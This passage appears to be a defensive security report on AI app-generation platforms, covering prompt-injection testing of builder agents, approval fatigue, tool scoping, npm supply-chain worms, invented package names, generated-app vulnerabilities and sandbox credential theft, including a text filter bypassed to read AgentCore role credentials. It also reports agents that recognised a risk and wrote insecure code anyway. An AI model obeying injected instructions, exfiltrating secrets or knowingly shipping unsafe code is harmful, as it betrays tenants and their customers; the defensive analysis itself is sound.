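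Anthropic calls the test highly permissive, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each attempt. Free sign-up on an app generation platform removes much of that protection. An attacker can open an account, work with the same builder agent as the florist, and refine a text on their own projects until it succeeds, before planting it where other tenants' agents will find it. They still don't know what the florist will ask for, so real success rates should be lower than those in the table. The platform can also watch for signs of this practice, such as a new account whose agent keeps reading slightly different versions of one page.

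The Fable 5.1 result also shows why a platform should test every model it uses. When a safety classifier flagged a request as a cybersecurity risk, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests in the test, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a breach, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted them. A platform that switches to a cheaper model at busy times has the same weakness if it has tested only its best model.

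Later models remain vulnerable to injected instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but also a greater tendency than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in such findings, but its results agree with those of the adaptive tests.

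### Asking the tenant for approval

A platform could make the agent ask before doing anything risky, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each permission request as the number grew, a problem known as approval fatigue. Its usage data showed that people accepted about 93% of Claude Code's requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often people approved dangerous ones.

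One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that allowed safe actions without asking, permission requests fell by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often when it went off course. The florist can't supervise the agent this way because she can't follow what it is doing. For people without technical knowledge, Anthropic recommends fixed limits that are always on.

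NVIDIA adds that a platform should never remember an approval for a risky action, since an attacker could later exploit the permission. Asking every time is tolerable only if such requests are rare. The platform could block most risky actions and ask only about a few that the florist understands, such as deleting her shop or sending customer data to a new company. The harness should write the question, because injected text can influence the wording if the agent writes it. The harness should base the question on the action it is about to carry out: "Send 340 customers' addresses to a company you haven't used before?"

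A classifier can take over some of the approvals. The one in Claude Code's automatic mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. The 17% figure doesn't measure deliberate attacks, but it is high enough that Anthropic treats the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox.

### Tools fixed to one project

To keep a file tool inside the florist's current project, the platform should let the model supply a file name but not a project number. The harness takes the project number from the florist's login when the session starts and keeps it where the model can't change it. It adds the number to each request and uses a credential that works only for that project.

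The software also needs to check the file name, because a link inside the project can point to a file outside it. Anthropic warns that the software must find out where a link leads before deciding whether to allow the request. If it checks the name before following the link, the agent can read files outside the project.

Attackers can also bypass a fixed tool. NVIDIA describes how they reach a restricted tool through one that the agent may use freely. If the agent can run commands and the sandbox can connect to the file service, a script can request another tenant's project without going through the harness. The file service must therefore reject any request from the sandbox that lacks a credential for the requested project.

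Limiting each tool to one project is safer than limiting it to one tenant. If a freelancer builds sites for 30 clients from one account, tenant-wide tools would expose all 30 to text planted in one site. Even with project-level limits, injected instructions can still make the florist's agent misuse her own data. Making tools read-only helps when a task doesn't require changes, because an agent that can only read her database can't delete her orders, though it might still leak them.

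### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

A platform can divide the work between two agents. A reading agent, with no tools and no access to the project, extracts specific facts from the untrusted text. The agent that acts sees only those facts. Anthropic describes using secondary agents this way, to pass structured facts to the main agent instead of raw text.

If the florist wants to offer courier delivery, the reading agent can read the courier's documentation and fill in a form with the web address for bookings, the names of the required fields and the maximum parcel weight. The harness checks that the address belongs to the courier and that the weight is a number. The form has no field for an instruction to copy the customer list.

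The protection depends on how strict the form is. A box for "other notes" would let the hostile instruction through, and a false fact in the right format can pass every check. Anthropic also warns against trusting the reading agent's output more than raw text just because it came from the platform's own system. An attacker who controls the reading agent could use that trust to make hostile text look reliable.

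Builder agents also need material that can't be reduced to fields on a form. For example, to change an imported shop template, the agent has to read the template's code, including the comments. Jha and colleagues note that researchers have tested this kind of isolation mainly on general tasks, and much less on software projects, where instructions and data are mixed together. The approach suits web research and connector messages better than code editing.

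### Keeping private data, untrusted text and outside communication apart

An agent is especially dangerous when it can read private data, take in untrusted text and communicate with the outside world, a combination many engineers call the lethal trifecta. An attacker can plant an instruction in the text that makes the agent collect the data and send it to them. A common rule is to allow an agent at most two of these abilities in any session. Anthropic is stricter and regards any agent as exposed if it can read private data and act on the user's behalf.

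A builder agent normally has all three, so the platform has to switch some off for each task. The agent can browse the web while it researches courier services, but it can't open the florist's customer records during that task. When it investigates a failed order, it can see the order but loses web access. The harness should start a new context when it switches from private data to the web. Otherwise, records the agent has already read stay in its context, and even a web search can leak a customer's name if the agent puts it in the query.

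Outside communication includes more than web requests. The preview URL is public, so an agent that writes customer addresses into the shop's home page has published them without contacting another server. The rule also doesn't stop delayed attacks. An agent without internet access can still add code that sends out customer addresses once the shop goes live, so the platform has to catch that code before publication.

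### A test with a scripted agent

A reviewer should first test the controls without a model, because a model might refuse the attack and hide a fault. They create two test tenants, A and B, each with a fake payment key and a fake customer record that contain unique markers. They then replace tenant A's model with a short program that outputs the tool calls an attacker would want.

The program tries to open B's files by name and through a link, query B's database, and change the agent's standing instructions. It also tries to delete A's app without approval. Then, in a session that has already loaded an untrusted page, it tries to read A's customer record, send A's marker to a server the reviewer controls, and write the marker to the public preview page. The platform fails if B's markers appear anywhere in A's session, if A's marker becomes visible outside, or if any forbidden change goes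 through. No model takes part, so any failure is the fault of the harness or its tools.

The reviewer then restores the real model and plants a harmless instruction in each of the ten routes, such as a request to add a marker phrase to a text file. If the instruction never succeeds in 300 runs on one route, its true success rate there is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. Testing all ten routes this way takes 3,000 runs in total, and showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs per route. The reviewer should repeat the test whenever the model or harness changes, and should include any fallback model. To check the agent's memory, they delete the planted text, open a new session and ask for an unrelated change. If the marker phrase reappears, the agent has stored the instruction.

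## Treating generated code and its dependencies as hostile

Limits on the builder agent's tools don't restrict the code it produces once that code is running. The florist's shop takes orders with no model involved, and anything the agent wrote or installed has the same access to customers and payments as the shop itself.

The shop might start sending each customer's address to an unfamiliar server for several reasons. The tenant may have asked for the code because the shop is a front for collecting personal data. The agent may have read a web page containing instructions to add it. Or the model may have made a mistake, such as leaving in a debugging tool that copies every order to an outside logging service. In all three cases the host sees the same program opening the same connection, which doesn't show why the code exists. A platform that applied strict limits only to suspicious accounts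 would miss injected code and honest errors, since both come from honest tenants.

The platform should therefore put the same limits on every sandbox, whatever made the code harmful. Staff need to know the cause afterwards, to decide whether to close the account, look for other tenants whose agents read the same page, or correct a template. Sandbox limits also do little to protect the florist's customers. Her app could show every order to anyone who asks while running in a perfectly isolated sandbox, and only a check of the app itself would find the fault.

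### When generated code runs

Generated code runs at five moments, each with different things in reach.

| Moment | What runs | What it can touch |
|---|---|---|
| Package installation | Install scripts from every package, including those that other packages require | Project files, environment variables and the network |
| Build | Build tools, their plugins and the project's settings | The same, plus the finished app, which they can alter |
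| Preview | The app's server code and its packages | Test data, secrets in the sandbox and logs that the builder agent reads |
| Production server | The published app | Customer records, the database credential and the payment key |
| End user's browser | The scripts on the page | Whatever the visitor types, and the visitor's login to the app |

Code in the browser runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits don't apply to it. If a hostile build plugin alters the florist's payment form, card numbers can go straight from a shopper's browser to a thief.

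The platform is most exposed during installation. A package's install scripts have traditionally run automatically, before anyone tests or scans the app, and they run even if the app never uses the package. The sandbox usually has internet access at that point because it has to download packages.

### Worms in the package registry

npm is the largest registry of JavaScript packages and also the name of the program that installs them. In September 2025 a worm, a piece of malware that spreads by itself, compromised more than 500 npm packages. An alert from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), explains how the worm, known as Shai-Hulud, spread. It searched each machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, logged in to npm as the developer it had robbed, and published infected versions of that developer's packages.

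A second wave followed within months. According to Microsoft, its code ran before installation finished and before any tests or security checks. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) adds that the code could destroy data and that it behaved differently on automated build servers. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* estimates that only 23% of the infections were on developers' own machines. Most of the build machines it reached were containers, much like a platform's sandboxes.

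The security research team Unit 42 reported that someone later published the source code of one variant, so other attackers could copy it. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that a worm called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages in August 2026. Together, those packages normally have over two billion installs a month, but this total is a poor guide to how many machines the worm reached.

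According to Microsoft, an install script starts the ChainDrop malware, which copies every environment variable, searches credential files, and tries the credentials it finds on cloud services and secret stores. If it finds an npm publishing token, it downloads each package the victim can publish, adds itself to the package, and republishes it with the smallest possible version increase. Many projects accept such small updates automatically.

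The malware also uses stolen GitHub credentials to add settings files for Claude and Visual Studio Code to the victim's repositories. When someone opens the project in either tool, the malware can run again. If the example platform installed packages where its code-hosting token was readable, one infected package could write to the source code of all 50,000 tenants.

npm 12, released in July 2026, no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the project has approved them. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) adds that it also refuses packages from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses by default. Almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 had run at install time, according to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, so the change closes the main route.

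Requiring approval for install scripts gives less protection on an app generation platform. npm keeps the list of approved scripts in package.json, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains, and the builder agent can edit that file. Some packages also need their scripts, and Gooding's examples include sharp, which processes images, and bcrypt, which protects passwords. If npm skips their scripts, installation appears to succeed, but the app fails later when it tries to load the packages. An agent trying to fix that error may well approve the script.

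The new default also lets the project's own scripts run, as Robert points out. That is reasonable when the developer wrote them, but a project on a platform may be a stranger's repository that the florist has just imported. The platform should keep the approval list in its own settings and also turn off the project's install scripts.

Attackers have already moved some malware out of install scripts. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a copycat of the legitimate package sorted-btree. The copycat's malware was inside an ordinary function and ran when an app used that function to store an item. It then fetched its next stage from a blockchain and deleted the trigger from its own code. The package first appeared on June 18, nine days after GitHub announced the npm change, and recorded millions of downloads. Antipov's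 *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026) reports a late September worm in both npm and PyPI, the main Python registry, that also started when someone ran the code.

Attackers still use install scripts. On October 8, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported an infected release of Tensorlake's software development kit. The release used an install script, according to Daws's *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (2026). A platform has to block these scripts and also assume that an installed package may run malicious code when the app runs.

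### Packages that models invent

A model can give an attacker an opening by naming a package that doesn't exist. The invented name sounds plausible because it combines familiar ones, such as those of a payment company and a web framework. Anyone can register an unused name on npm, so an attacker can ask popular models for common kinds of code, note which nonexistent packages recur, and publish malware under those names. When an agent next suggests one of them, the installation succeeds and the app gets the malware.

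In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages suggested by commercial models and 21.7% of those suggested by open models did not exist. The researchers repeated a set of prompts that had produced invented names, running each ten times, and 43% of the names appeared every time, so an attacker could predict many of them.

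Those models are much older than the ones builder agents use now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current risk. An agent that installs packages itself also corrects many invented package names after reading the error from the failed installation. Once an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no such error. Jha and colleagues still treat invented packages as a current threat in their 2026 survey, but a platform should measure its own rate by logging every request for a name the registry doesn't have. If the example platform's agents made 20,000 installation requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would give an attacker 20 chances a day.

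Attackers also register likely misspellings of package names. A worm in February 2026 spread through 19 such packages, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). A platform can block both attacks by installing only packages whose names are on a list of known packages.

### How often generated apps have vulnerabilities

Even without a hostile package, the code the model writes is often unsafe. The audit of 200 apps mentioned earlier comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). The researchers searched GitHub for projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, and kept the 9,041 apps in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of both the later changes and the lines of code. They then audited a random 200 of the 984 that were web apps with a working public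 address.

Two coding agents, each with two sets of security instructions, examined every app. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent used harmless probes to test whether each was exploitable. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed the ones it found exploitable, and counted a vulnerability only if both agreed.

This left 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 apps (91.0%) had at least one. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. Broken access control affected 64% of the apps. When two outside experts audited 20 of the apps without seeing the results, they found nothing the agents had missed.

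The study didn't compare these apps with apps written by people, so it doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Its open-source projects may also differ from an app built for a florist's shop. But if each of the example platform's 50,000 tenants published one app like those in the sample, about 45,500 apps would have at least one vulnerability.

Deng and colleagues traced the vulnerabilities to eight failure modes.

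| Failure mode | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Security rule nobody stated | 55.5% | A page displays outside text without making it safe |
| Design meant for a demonstration | 14.7% | The app "encrypts" login tokens with an encoding anyone can reverse |
| Change not applied everywhere | 9.3% | New routes require a key, but 11 older ones don't |
| Repair that weakens security | 8.4% | A login with a fixed password gets round an error |
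| Step left to the user | 6.1% | The owner commits a database backup to a public repository |
| Forgotten task | 4.2% | Password checking is still on the to-do list at launch |
| Invented technical detail | 1.1% | The app calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
| Insecure instruction | 0.8% | Project notes ask for an API key in the code, hidden by a simple cipher |

To test remedies, the researchers recreated 70 of these situations and gave GPT-5.6 models the same tasks under eight setups, with three runs of each. With a short prompt from a non-expert, the mid-range model reintroduced the vulnerability in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%, and putting security instructions in the harness cut it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its own changes lowered it only to 23.8%. The strongest model tested did no better than the mid-range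 one, but the test did not include newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

A detailed technical prompt raised the rate sharply, to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. A platform could cause the same problem without noticing if its harness expands the florist's two sentences into a technical plan. The platform should test the plan it actually sends to the model.

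In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent recognised the risk and wrote the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or a comment. A florist using the platform to build an app won't read comments in the code, so if the agent reports an unresolved security risk, the harness should block publication until it is fixed.

### Missing row-level rules

In many generated apps, the visitor's browser talks directly to the database service using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. This is safe only if the database checks who is asking for each record. Row-level security does this through rules attached to a table, such as one that shows an order only to the shopper who placed it. If the orders table has no such rule, a stranger can use the public key to request every order.

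CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, records this fault in sites that Lovable generated up to April 2025 and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, and a colleague had scanned 1,645 Lovable apps and found missing or inadequate rules in 170 of them, about 10%, affecting 303 database endpoints. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) cites the finding as a warning about taking generated prototypes into production. The fault was in the generated apps, whereas the 2026 exposure of Lovable projects involved the platform's own API.

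Lovable disputed the entry, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting their apps' data. Like Replit's table of duties, this puts too much responsibility on the florist, who may not notice that the rules are missing because the shop works perfectly without them. The platform chose the database design and can test it for every tenant.

Checking that each table has a rule is too weak, since a rule can allow everyone in. The platform should run the two-shopper test described earlier, add a visitor without a login, and have all three try to read, change and delete private records.

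### One flaw in thousands of apps

Apps built on one platform tend to share templates and frameworks, and therefore their flaws. On December 3, 2025, the developers of React, a widely used library for web interfaces, disclosed CVE-2025-55182, a vulnerability with the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could run code on a server by sending it one crafted request, without logging in. The flaw was in React Server Components, which prepare parts of a page on the server. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, included them, so a newly created Next.js app could be vulnerable before anyone changed its code. Apps that ran React only in the browser were not affected.

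Vercel and Cloudflare, which host many such apps, added firewall rules to block the attack while owners updated their apps. Vercel also stopped accepting new deployments with vulnerable versions of Next.js. A firewall rule may miss a new variation of the attack, so the apps still needed the corrected software. On December 5, a hurried change Cloudflare made in response to the flaw caused an outage of about 25 minutes.

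Suppose 30,000 apps on the example platform have a flaw of this kind. If one rebuild takes two minutes and the platform can run 200 at once, updating them all takes five hours. A firewall rule can protect the apps during those hours, but only if the platform doesn't have to wait for each tenant to start a rebuild. The platform therefore needs a record of the package versions in every published app and the right to rebuild an app for an urgent security fix.

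### Choosing the controls

Pinning records the exact version and checksum of each package, so a project doesn't accidentally install a new release published by a worm. It doesn't protect a project when an agent adds a package for the first time, which happens constantly on a platform where people keep starting projects. The platform can help by using a tested set of versions in its templates by default.

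Waiting before installing a new release gives others time to examine it. More than 30,000 packages reach npm each day, hundreds of them malicious, and a person confirms each detection before GitHub, which runs npm, acts. The installer pnpm waits 24 hours by default, and GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, waits three days. npm's own delay is off by default, as Robert notes. Three days seems a sensible start, but it wouldn't have stopped indexed-btree, which was on npm from June and became publicly known in September.

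Security fixes have to skip the delay, as they do in Dependabot. The platform should use an independent vulnerability database to identify them, because an attacker can call any release urgent.

A registry mirror is the platform's own copy of the packages it allows. Sandboxes install only from the mirror, which can enforce the delay, refuse unknown names and remove a bad package for everyone at once. They then don't need access to the public registry. But a malicious package that gets into the mirror is available to every tenant, so code in a sandbox must never be able to write to it. These checks are still needed when packages have signed records of where they were built. In May 2026, Unit 42 reported malicious npm packages with valid records, after attackers had got into legitimate build systems.

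Secure templates address the largest category of failure in the audit, which was breaking rules that nobody had stated. A template can include working logins, private database tables and safe handling of visitors' text, so the agent doesn't have to add them. The agent may still weaken these protections when it fixes an error, so the platform should retest them after every change.

### What scanning misses

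Lovable runs a quick, basic scan when a user publishes an app. Replit's Security Agent, introduced in April 2026, combines conventional scanners with a model that examines how the app works and whether a flaw is exploitable. A scan can take 15 minutes on a large project, according to Tessl's *Replit launches “Security Agent” to scan and fix vulnerabilities in AI-built apps* (2026). The user has to start the scan, review the findings and republish the app, so the people who most need it may never run it.

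Longer scans also produce more findings than a non-technical tenant, such as a florist, can judge. Waseem and colleagues scanned seven small prototypes with one automated tool, which reported 970 issues, or about 139 per prototype. Deng and colleagues confirmed about six vulnerabilities per app and, after merging duplicates, rejected 44% of the candidate findings. The two studies used different apps and tools, but a platform can't forward raw scanner output to its tenants. It should keep a short list of serious faults that it can confirm by testing, block publication of any app that has one, and have the agent repair the fault.

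A scan can't detect code that a package downloads after publication, as indexed-btree did. Malware may also stay inactive in a test environment, and a flaw such as the one in React may be unknown on the day of the scan. Faults in the app's purpose are even harder to detect, because a scanner can't determine whether the florist's delivery drivers should see customers' phone numbers. A clean scan therefore doesn't justify looser limits on the running app, and the platform has to scan published apps again as new vulnerabilities become known.

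### A release checklist

The platform can run the first seven checks automatically before each publication. Staff should practise the last one a few times a year.

1. Every package comes from the mirror at a pinned version, and none is less than three days old unless it fixes a listed vulnerability.
2. A test package and a test project each contain a harmless install script that would create a marker file. Neither marker appears, even after the builder agent edits the project's approval list.
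3. A request for an invented package name fails and doesn't fall through to the public registry.
4. No package in the finished app has a known critical vulnerability.
5. A visitor without a login and two test shoppers can't read, change or delete one another's private records.
6. The files sent to the browser contain no secret keys, and the project has no unfinished login checks or unresolved security warnings from the agent.
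7. The checksum of the app about to go live matches the one the platform scanned.
8. Staff can list every published app that contains a chosen package version, then rebuild those apps within the target time without action from tenants.

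## Keeping secrets out of reach of generated code

Some hostile code will pass every release check, and what it can steal then depends on which secrets it can read. Copies, logs and backups often spread secrets beyond where their owner put them.

### Where secrets sit

| Place | Example | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser code | A payment key in the page's scripts | Anyone who opens the site |
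| Source files | A password in a settings file | Collaborators, anyone with a copy of the project, the builder agent and every program in the sandbox |
| Chat history | A key the florist pasted into a request | Collaborators, the model provider and the builder agent in later turns |
| Environment variables | The database password | Every program in the sandbox, including install scripts |
| Build logs | A connection string in an error message | Anyone who can open the log, including the builder agent and support staff |
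| Sandbox snapshots | A login file that a command-line tool saved | Any program in a sandbox that starts from the snapshot |
| Metadata service | Temporary cloud credentials | Every program on the machine, unless the network blocks it |
| Harness | The model API key | The harness alone, if it runs on a separate machine |

Browser code is the easiest place to search for secrets, because an attacker only has to visit the site. Some keys belong there, such as the public database key that row-level rules make safe. Others get there when the model writes a secret key into the page or a build tool copies one in. Intruder's *What 5 Million Apps Revealed About Secrets in JavaScript* (2026) reports more than 42,000 exposed tokens of 334 kinds, some of them active and critical, in JavaScript bundles, the script files a site sends to the browser. At the same rate, the example platform's 50,000 apps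 would expose about 420 tokens, though the rate for generated apps may be quite different. RedHunt Labs' *Echoes of AI Exposure* reports thousands of secrets from a scan of vibe-coded sites alone.

A key deleted from a source file remains in Git's history. Researchers who analysed 10,331 Android and iOS apps found that developers removed secrets in later versions but frequently forgot to revoke them, according to the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025* (2025). A platform that finds an exposed key should therefore revoke it before cleaning up the file.

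The florist is most likely to expose a key by pasting it into the chat. Replit's *Development and production* tells users not to paste a database connection string into a chat, support ticket or screenshot. Deleting the message may not be enough, because a saved checkpoint can still contain the key. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback restores the AI conversation along with the code and database. The interface should offer a separate field that sends keys straight to a secret store, without putting them in the model's context.

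Many platforms encrypt stored secrets and then deliver them to the app as environment variables. Encryption protects the secrets if a disk is stolen, but the running code gets the plain values, so anyone who can change the code can in effect read them. According to Replit's *Secrets*, organisation members who aren't owners can see a secret's name but not its value, yet they can get the value by having the app print it. Wix's *Secrets Manager* describes a narrower design, in which only backend code and two management roles can read a secret. This keeps secrets out of the browser, but hostile backend code can still read them. Someone who breaks into the control plane can also read them, as in Vercel's April 2026 exposure of environment variables.

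Logs and snapshots can keep copies of secrets after the sandbox is gone. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced a feature that saves whatever an agent writes to a chosen folder and attaches the folder to a new microVM when the session resumes. This preserves the florist's unfinished work, but it would also preserve a key a tool had written there. The platform should leave login and settings files out of snapshots and fetch secrets afresh each time a session resumes.

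### How a metadata service supplies credentials

Cloud providers built metadata services so that operators wouldn't have to store long-lived keys on their machines. The operator attaches a role, a named set of permissions, to a machine. The provider creates temporary credentials for that role and serves them at a fixed local address, 169.254.169.254. A program on the machine fetches the credentials, uses them to sign its requests to storage or other cloud services, and fetches new ones when they are about to expire.

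Any program running on the machine can request secrets without a password. This is reasonable when the operator chose every program there, but a sandbox runs programs that the operator has never seen, and they can make the same request.

A microVM's separate kernel keeps generated code away from the host and the neighbouring sandboxes, but the metadata service has to be reachable from inside the microVM to be useful. Even when the isolation works perfectly, the code can read the role's credentials, and an attacker can then use them from a computer elsewhere. Containers can be more dangerous, because if a container can reach its host's metadata service, the code gets the host's role. On the example platform, that role might be able to start machines or open storage belonging to all 50 sandboxes on the host.

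### What researchers found in AgentCore

Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running AI agents. Its Runtime hosts an agent's own program, much like the harness on an app generation platform. Its Code Interpreter runs code that agents write, so it corresponds to the sandbox. AWS offered a Code Interpreter mode that it described as completely isolated, with no external network access.

In September 2025, Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that code in this mode could read the credentials of the role attached to it. The researcher noticed that the sandbox could still reach Amazon's storage service through its API, so the credentials had to be somewhere inside. His first requests to the metadata service failed because AgentCore rejected any code that contained the service's address or part of its path. The filter checked the text of the code rather than the connections it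 made, so trivial changes to the text got past it.

He then used the credentials outside the sandbox to call AWS services that the sandbox couldn't reach. Network isolation therefore didn't protect customers who had relied on it to contain an interpreter with a powerful role. The theft would also be hard to trace, because AWS records the thief's actions under the interpreter's identity and by default doesn't log who runs code in an interpreter.

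AWS answered that this was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for limiting the role. Its *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can read the credentials, whatever the network mode. That warning is adequate for a cloud engineer, but the florist will never see it, so a platform built on such a service has to enforce the limits itself.

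Unit 42 reported a related problem to AWS in November 2025 and disclosed it in 2026. AgentCore's metadata service answered requests without first requiring a session token. Unit 42 also found that code could send stolen credentials out through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.

A session token protects against server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets an attacker make an application fetch an address of their choosing. If the florist's shop can import a picture from any web address, a visitor could enter the metadata service's address, and the shop might display the credentials instead of a picture. Version 2 of the service blocks most such attacks. Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime* explains that a program must send a different type of request, called PUT, to obtain a token before it can retrieve anything. The visitor controls the address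 but usually can't change the type of request or attach the token.

Code running inside the sandbox can do both. Unit 42 therefore treats the missing token as a serious weakness in the Runtime, where outsiders shouldn't be able to run code. In the Code Interpreter, which exists to run code, it finds that code can get the credentials through either version, though more easily through the older one. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* later described reading role credentials through version 2 from inside AgentCore's microVMs.

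On February 14, 2026, AWS made version 2 the only option for newly deployed agents. The same applies to new code interpreters and browsers in accounts that had never used AgentCore's microVMs. In accounts that had, those two tools accept both versions by default. Owners of older agents can turn off version 1 with a setting described in AWS's *RuntimeMetadataConfiguration*. These changes protect agents that have ordinary web flaws, but they don't keep credentials from generated code.

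A platform can solve the problem for its sandboxes by giving them no role. BeyondTrust points out that AgentCore's interpreters and browsers can run without one, which leaves no role credentials to steal. AgentCore's Runtime requires a role, so the harness should run there only with very narrow permissions and never share its microVM with generated code. The platform should also block access to the metadata address, using controls outside the sandbox. Murali, in *AI Agent Security*, describes how Postman, which makes API tools, does this for its coding agent. The sandbox's network layer blocks metadata and internal addresses, and a separate runner holds the credentials and carries out actions for the agent.

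BeyondTrust also found that logs can expose credentials. A customer can have the Code Interpreter record the code it receives and the output it returns, which helps to detect theft. But if the code prints credentials, the log will contain them too. The platform should remove credentials from output before storing it and restrict access to these logs as tightly as access to the secret store.

### How a credential broker works

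Removing the role deals with cloud credentials, but the florist's shop still has to prove its identity to the payment company. A credential broker lets the shop prove its identity without holding the key. Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* how Vercel built one into the host's firewall, outside the microVM, where generated code can't change it.

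The harness sets the rules when it creates the sandbox. Each rule specifies a domain, a header (a labelled line at the start of a web request) and the secret that belongs in that header. The shop's code then sends its request without the secret. The firewall intercepts the connection and reads the destination's domain name, which is sent unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection.

The rest of the request is encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt it before adding anything. Vercel's firewall creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and has the sandbox trust it, which lets the firewall impersonate the payment company. The firewall decrypts the request, adds the key and sends everything to the real company over a new encrypted connection. Inside the sandbox, the exchange looks like a normal request and reply, and the payment key isn't in any file or environment variable.

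Some libraries won't start without a key, so the platform can supply a meaningless placeholder for the broker to replace with the real one. A reviewer should check that no permitted address returns the request's headers in its reply, because the generated code would then receive the real key.

Ubl and Arora stress that the broker must overwrite any header of the same name that the code has already set. Otherwise hostile code could insert the attacker's own key. If the florist stores files with a large storage company, that code could upload her customer list to the attacker's account there, and the traffic would still go to an approved domain.

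The rules can be narrower than a domain. In Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a rule can depend on the request's path, type, query parameters and headers. Builders can easily miss that a request matching none of a domain's rules still goes through unchanged, without the florist's key but with any key the code has added. The platform should list the permitted requests first and end with a rule that rejects everything else. Vercel's example adds a key to POST requests under one path and returns error 403, "forbidden", for all others.

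On a shared platform, the broker must also choose the right tenant's key. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a broker that runs on the same machine as the sandbox and looks up the key by the sandbox's identifier. The generated code can't change the identifier because the platform supplies it, as it does the project number for the agent's file tools. The broker can also open one tenant's section of a file store directly, so the sandbox doesn't need a storage key.

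Brokers don't cover every kind of connection. Vercel's can't add credentials to Postgres database connections, so the platform must either put a password with limited database access in the sandbox or provide another way to reach the data. Traffic that the rules allow by IP address also bypasses the broker. Sandbox0's *Network Policy* lists other cases where brokering fails, including programs that accept only one certificate and older programs that must read a key from a file or environment variable. Brokering also fails when a program uses its key to calculate a signature, because a placeholder would produce the wrong signature.

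### A ten-minute hijack under four designs

Code can do damage with a key that it can use but not copy. In an invented example, an attacker controls a florist's app for ten minutes before the platform shuts it down and removes the hostile code. The payment company accepts ten requests a second, so the attacker can send 6,000 in that time. The key allows those requests to charge customers' saved cards, issue refunds and read the records of the shop's 340 customers.

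| Design | During the ten minutes | After the platform removes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Key in browser code | Up to 6,000 requests of any kind | Full use of the key until someone revokes it |
| Key in an environment variable | The same | The same |
| Broker with the full key | The same, through the broker | No further use of the key |
| Broker, with a key for new charges only and limits on the amount | No refunds or customer records, and no more than $1,500 in charges | No further use of the key |

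In the first design, the attacker doesn't need to hijack the app, because any visitor can copy the key from the page, perhaps months before an attack. Moving the key to an environment variable is a real improvement because the attacker then has to get code running on the server. But once they do, the consequences are the same. If the florist takes three days to revoke the key, the attacker can send about 2.6 million more requests, assuming the payment company doesn't intervene.

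The broker ends the attacker's access when the hijack ends, but it does much less to protect the customers. If the payment company returns 100 records per request, four requests can copy all 340 records in less than a second.

In the fourth design, the platform uses a key that can only create charges, if the payment company offers one. It sends each request through a proxy that checks the amount. Vercel's firewall can forward requests to a customer's own proxy with a signed token that identifies the sandbox, and the proxy should verify this token. In this example, the proxy allows up to $150 per charge and $1,500 in any hour. The hourly limit is essential because, without it, 6,000 charges of $150 would total $900,000. The money goes to the florist's own account, so she can return it. She issues refunds herself on the payment company's site.

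But the attacker can use up the hourly limit and prevent honest customers from paying, and orders on a busy Valentine's Day might also use it up. None of the four designs protects what shoppers type into the hijacked app, or what the app can read from its own database during those ten minutes.

### Limiting what a key opens and how long it lasts

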